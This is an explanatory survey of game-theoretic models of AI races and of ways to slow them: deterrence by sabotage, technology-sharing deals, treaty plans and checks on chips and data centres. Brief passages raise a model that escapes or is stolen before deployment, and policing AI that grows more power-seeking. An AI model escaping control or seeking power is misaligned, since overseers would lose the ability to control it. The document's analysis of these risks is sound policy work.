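Two states each have one of three levels of knowledge, and in every round each has a chance of moving up a level. A state can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it less well. At the third level, deployment is safe. Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is a number between 0 and 1 that Stafford and colleagues call enmity.

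The following illustration assumes that a laggard will certainly lose if it waits, and that deploying now carries a 20 percent chance of disaster. If deploying achieves nothing, the laggard still loses.

| Laggard's chance of winning by deploying now | Enmity *e* | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from deploying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Deploy |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Wait |
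| 5% | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Wait |

A laggard is therefore most dangerous when it greatly fears losing and is still close enough to win. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better, so closing the gap can make the race safer. But if the laggard was waiting because it had little chance of winning or little to fear from losing, closing the gap makes the race more dangerous. A leader may also take a risk it would otherwise avoid, to win before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

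Restraint can last until the technology is safe if enmity is low enough. Suppose two states are level, so that each expects to lose *e*/2 on average by waiting. Let *m* be the chance that deploying a cautious version ends the race, whether by victory or disaster, and δ the chance that it causes a disaster. Deploying then saves a state *m* × *e*/2 and costs it δ. In the cases for which Stafford and colleagues prove the result, neither state takes any risk if

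*e* × *m* ≤ 2δ.

If *m* is 50 percent and δ is 5 percent, this requires *e* to be at most 0.2, which means losing is at most a fifth as bad as a disaster. Stafford and colleagues think the United Kingdom would be unlikely to cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might. Their model leaves out governments that consider losing as bad as a disaster, which would be even harder to restrain.

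### Why safer technology can bring more danger

Safety research makes a given system less likely to cause a disaster, but it can also lead a state to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each attempt with the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster, both states can hold back in equilibrium and use a less powerful version if the laggard catches up. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race.

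Cutting the risk further would help, because the states are already as reckless as they can be. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until they can make powerful weapons much safer, or concentrate on making less powerful versions safe enough for states to prefer them. The second suggestion is easier to follow, because researchers can seldom know which side of such a threshold two governments are on. The thresholds apply to the safest equilibrium available, and states that distrust each other may end up in a worse one.

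### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader can also give its rival a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

In each round, two states decide whether to pay for AI research. Each discovery brings immediate benefits and has a small chance of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race and benefits the winner at the loser's expense. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the laggard starts its own research or the leader stops sharing, the deal ends and both states return to competing.

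If the leader shares technology with a laggard that agrees to stay out of the race, the leader is certain to make the breakthrough first. The laggard gets technology without paying for the research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. A cash payment would often be less reliable, because the laggard would fall further behind while it stayed out of the race. Eventually it would be too weak to threaten to return, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard strong enough to race again, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise.

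Each side's willingness to make a deal depends on the size of the gap. In one example, research produces a discovery in 40 percent of rounds, and one discovery in ten is the breakthrough. The deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. With a lead of three or more, the leader isn't worried enough about a race to keep sharing. If the loss from defeat is 1 per round instead of 4, no deal works at any gap, because the leader no longer minds racing. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier in this model.

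Stafford and Trager find this pattern when discoveries are frequent, each is unlikely to be the breakthrough, and the stakes are high. Ordinary AI must also be valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research, but not so valuable that the leader refuses to share it. If ordinary AI is worth less, a laggard far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes even if the leader gives it nothing.

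The deal can last without perfect monitoring. If the leader cannot see the laggard's research, the deal can still hold when the breakthrough is far off or when accidents are likely or costly. An accident would reveal the secret research and end the sharing. If instead the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. Bad luck may still end this deal, because a leader that has discovered nothing new for a long time may have nothing left to give.

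Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, but many countries without them objected to a permanent division between those that had the bomb and those that did not. American intelligence estimated that several of these countries could build one within a decade. The superpowers then added a duty to share peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

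Security guarantees from allies also contributed to that result, and the historian Swango denies that the United States saw the treaty as a trade of technology for restraint. Some of the studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of those studies found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Helping a rival with a related technology can bring the rival closer to the dangerous one, and in AI the same chips and researchers often serve both.

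The deal also requires a large concession from the laggard, which must accept that the leader will win. In the model, the laggard accepts this because it would probably lose anyway. A Chinese government that expected the winner to dominate the world would need much more than a steady supply of older American models to accept, especially since the best Chinese models are only months behind. The deal removes a competitor but doesn't slow the leader's research, so the leader must still choose to use the extra time for safety.

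### Deterrence by sabotage

Tan assumes that the loser of the race to AGI could not retaliate. If so, a state that wanted to deter the leader would have to threaten it before the leader built AGI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might secretly corrupt its training or even attack its data centres. As *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* summarises the argument, AI projects are easier to attack than to defend because they depend on expensive, exposed equipment that takes a long time to replace. If no state could finish such a project alone, each would have to develop AI on terms that its rivals accepted.

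The threat must be credible, so a state must prefer sabotage to its other options once its rival is racing. In RAND's example with a shared cost of 12, a state whose rival is racing gets 32 if it keeps pacing and 48 if it races too. Suppose sabotage would restore joint pacing, worth 60, but provoke retaliation. Sabotage is then better than racing only if the expected loss from retaliation is below 12. A state that could not speed up would accept an expected loss of up to 28, so its threat is more credible. A serious risk of nuclear war would outweigh the gain from sabotage in both cases.

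A smaller attack would carry less risk of war, but it might achieve very little. In the quantitative model in *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, destroying even 90 percent of a country's existing AI chips causes only a short delay, because the country adds more computing power each year than the year before. Attacking chip factories early causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. But by the time governments have clear evidence that superintelligence is close, the leading country will have installed most of the chips it needs.

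Combining the two kinds of attack keeps them effective for longer, but the government of the attacked country can give most of its surviving chips to one project. Moving 90 percent of them to the leading laboratory nearly cancels the combined attack's effect. After a weaker attack, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the leading American laboratory could end up with more computing power than before. No simulated attack launched in the year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive delays it by more than three years, and the attacker would have to hit several dozen targets in a nuclear-armed country.

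These results depend on forecasts of chip production and of how fast AI improves its own software. The model also covers only the destruction of computing power, so it leaves out killing researchers or cutting electricity, which might cause longer delays. Within those limits, the results suggest that sabotage can give states more time to reach an agreement but cannot replace one.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that detection is harder than the proponents of MAIM acknowledge. A state that misses a secret project will not attack in time, while one that mistakes ordinary work for a final push may start a needless war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence also requires governments to share the belief that moving ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or war. They expect deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and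 software will let states build powerful systems with less equipment. They see some value in the time it provides, but warn that states may use that time to build AI systems for policing their rivals, which might make the systems more inclined to seek power.

Sabotage can hold back a race only while states can recognise a dangerous project early, stop it for long enough to matter, and expect retaliation to harm them less than letting the project continue would.

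### Mutually assured compute destruction

In July 2026 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that combines a treaty with a threat of destruction. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate about 98.5 percent of existing ones. They move these chips to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability limit that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s the governments pause once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

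The AI Futures Project estimates that a government using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan has to achieve its aims before then, and before the treaty breaks down. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, whereas the START treaties limited American and Russian weapons for decades.

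To discourage cheating, the plan leaves each country able to destroy the other's computing power. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by Friedman, describes a proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Each side could then carry out its threat without bombing the other's homeland, which makes the threat more credible than one to strike Shanghai or Virginia. But Friedman argues that valuable, exposed data centres would also tempt a government to strike first in a crisis, because it might lose its own at any moment. Nuclear submarines, by contrast, are stabilising because they let a state retaliate after an attack, so it does not need to hurry.

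*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, also argues that the country less dependent on AI chips could gain by destroying both sides' data centres, even if nobody had cheated. It adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts who disagree to judge whether a training method was dangerous. In the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping settle one such dispute by threatening and yelling at each other. The critique objects that states will not put their economies at a rival's mercy without agreed procedures for settling disputes.

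One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited proposals for a better arrangement. This reply supports the plan over doing nothing, but does not address the concern about a false alarm. For the threat to be stable, both countries would need to lose about equally from using it, agree on what counts as a violation, and have time to check a suspected violation before acting. A disputes procedure could help with the last two conditions, but if one country's economy relied much more heavily on AI, the two countries would also need to make their losses more equal.

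### What companies and governments have said

Employees of the leading companies asked for an international effort the same month. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories by late July, warned that automated AI research might outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research.

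They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement is a request for the means to slow down and does not commit anyone to using them. It is good evidence that many people in the race see a collective problem, but weaker evidence about what their employers would give up. The think tank IFP supported some preparation but noted that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies.

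Amodei's September essay proposed four ascending levels of coordination with China. Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, describes them as running from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. Starting with biological weapons makes sense because neither government would gain much by letting terrorists make them. A speed limit restricts something that both governments want, so each has more reason to cheat.

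President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay's publication. Rendall and colleagues also quote his claim that the United States is "leading China, and all others". According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Altman replied by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". It also accused him of trying to exclude China from global AI governance.

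A newspaper's attack on an American executive is not conclusive evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer from Washington. The dialogue that Bessent described in November is a modest form of cooperation that lets both sides keep their positions in the race. It does not bind either government to slow down, so none of the three mechanisms is operating between them yet.

### Asking a rival to slow down while widening the lead

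Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety and also wants to deny it advanced chips. Sinha sees a contradiction, because Amodei's essay gives much more space to restricting chips than to sharing information with China about incidents. In Sinha's reading of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a laggard stops exploiting the leader's caution when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and taking away its chips doesn't make it more afraid.

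The model's equations support his point. In one version, the winner gets everything and extra speed is very likely to decide the race. If the laggard thinks the harm from a catastrophe would be twice the value of a safe victory, it will join a pause only while the leader's chance of winning is below about 58 percent. If it thinks the harm would be three times that value, the limit rises to about 77 percent. Export controls push the leader's chance up towards these limits, while shared evidence of danger could raise the limits.

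In Stafford and Trager's model, by contrast, a laggard is more willing to accept a deal the further behind it is. This is because its only alternative is to fund more research, which becomes less worthwhile as the gap grows, whereas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* it can cut corners on safety and perhaps still win. Stafford and Trager's deal also gives the laggard technology in return for staying out, while export controls give it nothing.

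The AI Futures Project expects China to welcome an enforced tie because China would otherwise lose the race. The reply to the critique accepts that this argument would be much weaker if China caught up or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, though the United States might then want a deal more. A growing American lead gives China more reason to negotiate but the United States less reason to offer anything.

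Chip controls are therefore easier to reconcile with an agreement if the United States offers to relax them in return for verified restraint. China would then have a benefit to lose by cheating, as in the technology-sharing deal. If Washington intends to keep the controls whatever China does, they give China no reason to comply. They may also increase what Stafford and colleagues call enmity, by leading China to believe that the United States would use a victory to keep it weak.

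The timing of the offer also affects its credibility. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to wait until its victory was certain before offering China a share of the benefits. By then China could no longer threaten to resume the race, so it would have to trust the United States to keep sharing. An offer made while China can still compete is easier to believe, but the United States would have to give up part of its lead before knowing whether the agreement will last.

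## Whether a rival's slowdown can be seen and believed

A state or company that offers to slow down has to convince a rival that it is doing so. In Fudenberg and Koh's two models, profit-seeking firms held back partly because each saw the other's moves immediately. Both papers also examine delays in learning about those moves. Delays make restraint harder, but shortening them does not always help.

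### When news of a stop travels slowly

In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh add a detection lag, a random delay between when one firm stops and when its rival finds out. Until proof arrives, the rival can't tell whether the firm is still racing or has already stopped.

Until its rival learns that it has stopped, a firm loses profits as the rival pulls ahead, and the rival's continued progress keeps the risk of disaster alive. If this lag is long enough, stopping first is worse than racing forever. The rival faces the same choice, so neither firm gains by stopping first if it expects the other to keep racing. The firms might still stop, but they can also get stuck in a race that they would have ended if each could see immediately when the other stopped.

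Take the earlier example with a hazard rate of 1 per year, in which stopping together was worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit and racing forever only 1.18 times. If α and β are again the rates at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, λ is the hazard and *r* the discount rate, the longest average lag at which a firm still gains by stopping first is

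(λ − α + β)/(*r*α).

In the example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and *r* is 0.1, so firms can tolerate an average lag of up to 15 years. This limit is so long only because the lag is random. If the lag were fixed, the limit would be about 2.3 years. With a random lag that averages 15 years, there is still a 6 percent chance that the news arrives before the disaster, and a joint stop is worth so much that this chance is enough. The limit is shorter when the danger is lower or firms are less patient. Cutting the hazard to 0.6 reduces it to 7 years, and tripling the discount rate reduces it to 5.

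### The temptation to stop second

If news arrives faster than this, the firms in the example always stop eventually. But each wants the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second keeps developing until the news arrives and stays ahead permanently. The following payoffs, in multiples of current yearly profit, come from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

| Average detection lag | Stopping first | Stopping second |
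|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 1 month | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| None | 10 | 10 |

This is a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in. With an average lag of a month, the firm that stops second gains only about 0.5 more than the first, while each month in which neither stops lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.6, so they have little reason to wait long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when news is fast enough, the expected delay beyond the point where fully informed firms would stop shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

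### When the rival might never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would slow down in return. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm is either rational or a "crazy type" that never stops, and trust is the belief that the rival is rational. A sane firm would also behave like the crazy type if it saw no danger in AI or wanted to win at any cost.

Rational firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow when it finds out. The table gives the probability each firm must assign to its rival being rational, calculated from the paper's formulas for the same example.

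| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |

With a four-year lag, the outcome depends on how much a firm trusts its rival to be rational. Below 7 percent trust, no firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Between 7 and 30 percent, an immediate stop and an endless race are both equilibria. Above 30 percent, a firm is willing to stop first, so an endless race between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust rises. If the odds that the rival is rational are twice the upper threshold, the chance of such a race is at most 25 percent.

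Faster news that a firm has stopped makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also weakens an agreement to stop on a fixed date, because each firm is tempted to keep racing until it sees that its rival has stopped. This is dangerous when news takes years, but when it takes months, the risk is low enough that both firms wait and neither stops.

Better monitoring can therefore make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose each firm thinks there is a little over an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If the average lag is above about 2.3 years, they can stop together. If better monitoring brings the lag below that, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. One firm becomes willing to stop first only when the lag falls below about seven months. In this example, the reversal happens only when each firm's trust that the other is rational is between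 about 7 and 12 percent. These trust levels are low because the hazard is high, with a 63 percent chance of disaster in a single year of racing. At a lower hazard, the firms would need more trust.

### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often use a model internally for some time before releasing it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time and add a fixed lag, *L*, between building a capability and deploying it. Rivals see only deployed models. Each firm follows a grim trigger strategy, holding back until it sees a breach.

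By the time its rival notices, a firm that breaks away has been racing for *L* units of time. Afterwards both go at full speed, so the rival never catches up. Let B(L) be the payoff from breaking away and P(0) the payoff from pacing together forever. When danger is in the middle range, where both racing and pacing can last, pacing is an equilibrium up to the lag at which

B(L) = P(0).

Fudenberg and Koh do not work out this limit for particular numbers. The calculation that follows applies their formula to the values used earlier for reversible slowdowns (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3), with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold. This gives

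B(L) = 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4*L*) and P(0) = 0.4,

so the longest lag that sustains pacing is about 0.61 units of time.

| Lag *L* | Payoff from breaking away | Payoff from pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |
| No limit | 0.417 | 0.400 |

With no lag, a firm that breaks away earns only what it would in a mutual race. With an unlimited lag, it earns 0.417, the same as a lone racer when firms could not respond to each other, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. At the limit of 0.61, the hidden head start raises its later profits by about 36 percent compared with a race between equals.

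The limit of 0.61 units does not convert directly into months, because the length of a unit depends on which of the example's rates is matched to the real world. If a discount rate of 3 per unit stands for 10 percent a year, a unit is 30 years and the limit is about 18 years. If a unit is one year, the limit is seven months, but the firm would then value profits a year away at only 5 percent of profits today. Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies. The limit is also very sensitive to the hazard. It is only 0.09 units at a hazard of 0.6, while at 1.0 or above pacing can be sustained at any lag.

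A company that delays a public release out of caution may make a joint slowdown harder to sustain, because the delay could also hide a growing lead. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through embedded evaluators. A company could then withhold a dangerous model from customers while still letting rivals know how capable it is. The case for disclosure may be stronger than their analysis suggests, because they assume that an AI model is dangerous only once it is deployed, whereas a real one could escape or be stolen earlier.

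### Knowing how capable a rival is

Disclosure could also intensify a race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that differ in research capability. Each chooses how safe to make its technology, and each unit of safety reduces its performance in the race by the same amount. The winner deploys its technology, and if it fails, the disaster harms both states equally. They compare cases in which states know neither state's capability, only their own, or both.

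When states learn each other's capabilities, those far apart compete less, because cutting corners would not change who wins, but those close together cut safety drastically. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. In one example, knowing both capabilities becomes riskier than knowing only one's own once decisiveness is high enough that a state can raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 percent by giving up 10 percentage points of safety. In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where the best performer always wins, knowing both was more dangerous between bitter rivals. Knowing neither capability is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own.

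Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States still built more than 1,000 by 1965, so its mistaken estimate cannot explain the whole build-up. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of openness with the launch of Sputnik in 1957, which revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space and led the United States to speed up its programme.

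The leading AI companies are only months apart, so publishing their internal capabilities could have the Sputnik effect if a small lead decides the race. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to contradict this because it deals with a different kind of knowledge. Its firms use what they see to work out whether the rival has kept to the slowdown. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states learn how capable a rival is and then choose their safety level once. They cannot make their own caution depend on what the rival does, and the paper leaves agreements with such conditions to future work.

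An inspector could report whether a company had stayed within an agreed limit without revealing much else about its work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a possible AI system that would read a company's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations to inspectors. Inspections would still reveal some other information. If the limit is on capability, rivals learn from a clean report that the company is below it, and a company far behind learns how far from the front it can safely be.

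### What inspectors could check in 2026

Most proposals for verifying an agreement start with computer chips, because chips are easier to count than ideas. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the task into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that known chips aren't used for anything forbidden. They think finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail.

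New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and in the worst case governments could halt production.

Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is about 5 percent of the total, over three times the share that the AI Futures Project's treaty plan leaves unlocated. Knowing a chip's owner also doesn't reveal its location. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers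 only 15 percent of the chips, although intelligence agencies can presumably find more.

Whether satellites can find a data centre depends mainly on its cooling equipment. The sizes below are in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Size | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling plant unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
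| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Little; it fits in a 12-metre container |

An automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. This is only one study, and nobody was trying to hide the sites. If a government did hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger end of that range would be difficult to hide.

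Small sites matter because some proposed limits are low enough for them to exceed. The treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. On the rough assumption that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a site with 1,000 chips would reach the lowest limit in about a month and the highest in about 80 years. The strictest limits are therefore the hardest to enforce, and governments may have to lower the looser ones over time as algorithms improve.

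Inside a known data centre, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a training run to check the company's account of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of what declared chips are doing, but does not address undeclared chips. If doubts remain, inspectors can have the machines switched off and check that they stay off. A complete halt at a known site is therefore easier to verify than a slower pace, because verifying a slower pace requires inspectors to understand what the machines are computing.

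Checks on training runs could also become less informative. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that much more efficient methods might make limits on training obsolete. It also warns that a model might gain dangerous abilities by using a lot of computing power when people run it after training. Inspectors would then have to monitor that use too, which the paper says might be feasible if it required clusters large enough to be monitored already.

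Research within companies is the hardest to see. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created about half of those advances using fewer than eight H100-equivalents. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers usually need more chips to prove that an idea is worth using, which makes their work easier to detect.

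Inspectors can also watch people. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers could advance the frontier, few enough to monitor. His 28 possible measures include full-time auditors at the leading companies, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Some of the other measures are not ready for use.

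Watching people will reveal less as AI systems take over research. A company could then speed up without hiring anyone, and the evidence would be in what it asks its own models to do. Scher's list includes monitoring those requests and restricting chips to approved models. Without a check like these, a rival would have to take a company's word that it was observing a waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days. Checks inside companies also wouldn't detect a secret government project. *The Closing Window* expects the absence of such a project to be about as hard to verify as the absence of hidden chips.

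### A treaty limited to what is visible

States have dealt with this problem before by banning only what they could detect. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the two superpowers could not agree on how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory. They left underground tests out, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

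The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not end the development of nuclear weapons. After 1963, both superpowers tested underground and carried out more tests than they had before. A similar AI treaty would cover new chips and data centres above about 10 megawatts, but not smaller clusters or most research. It would slow development only to the extent that progress depends on large clusters. Scher gives evidence both for and against that dependence.

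Exempting activity that is hard to detect would also be riskier for AI than it was for nuclear testing. An underground test mostly spared other countries the fallout, whereas a superintelligence built in a small hidden data centre could endanger everyone. Better seismology made underground tests easier to detect over the years, but better algorithms reduce the size of the data centre needed to cheat.

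An agreement on large data centres also becomes harder to sustain over time if countries keep adding chips during a pause. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the extra chips let a country that cheats advance faster, so the other has less time to respond than it would have had earlier in the pause, even if the gap in their capabilities before the breach is the same. Monitoring has to improve to make up for this, and once its cost exceeds what either country gains from cooperating, voluntary cooperation ends. The paper suggests including a detection standard in the agreement that tightens over time, or scheduling an earlier end to the pause.

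## How the number of developers and the gaps between them matter

Each additional developer in a slowdown is one more to inspect. Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that some safety researchers think a small number of developers would be easier to monitor. The number of developers and the gaps between them can also affect how careful each one is when nobody is monitoring them.

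### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this effect. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The variable *e* is enmity, as in Stafford and colleagues' later model, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

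When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by neglecting safety. Even a weak team can win by being reckless when μ is small.

Suppose first that all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader then needs to cut safety only enough to discourage the second team from competing. With a lead of Δ and enmity *e*, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. If its lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, for example, its safety level is 0.8. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, for a payoff of about 0.4. It has no reason to do so, because it gets 0.4 by letting the leader win. If enmity were 1, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.4.

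The following chances of disaster come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with μ set to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous here. With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer together, so the leader has less room for caution.

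Knowing a rival's capability can raise the danger for the same reason. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and one has a capability of 1.9. If that team knows only its own capability, it will choose a safety level of 0.95, because it will probably win anyway. If it learns that its rival's capability is 1.85, it will cut its safety level to 0.05. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.5, it will raise its safety level to 1, but on average the added danger in close races outweighs this gain.

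Both results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. So when μ is 10 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. And when capability and enmity both matter little, full information can be safer than private information. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if the teams know both capabilities and 78 percent if each knows only its own.

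The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's carelessness matters more relative to the winner's. A state that takes more care then reduces only its own chance of winning, while both states benefit from the lower risk of disaster.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

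In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can always be safer by going slower, and each extra team brings its own capability. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead hold the industry's total resources fixed as more firms share them. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. They find that spreading the same total across more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk of doom when AGI arrives.

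A simpler contest illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its AGI is safe is the fraction of its resources it spends on safety. Losing is as bad as a disaster. With *n* equal firms, spending 1 percent more on speed raises a firm's chance of winning by about (1 − 1/*n*) percent. That is 0.5 percent with one rival and 0.8 percent with four, because a firm with a smaller chance of winning has more to take from the others. Each firm moves money into speed until the ratio of speed to safety spending reaches 1 − 1/*n*. If the industry has 90 to spend in total, two firms will together put 30 into speed and 60 into safety, while five will put 40 into speed and 50 into safety, which raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 44 percent.

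Gan reaches a similar result without fixing total computing power. In his model, each new lab brings its own computing power, but he holds the danger of a given pace constant, so adding labs changes only their incentives. A single lab would have no rival to beat and would bear all the danger itself, so it would choose the same pace that a common rule would set.

| Labs | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
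|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Most of the increase comes with the second lab, so merging five labs into four would achieve nothing in this example. Labs cannot go above 95 percent because the other 5 percent goes to safety. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five labs.

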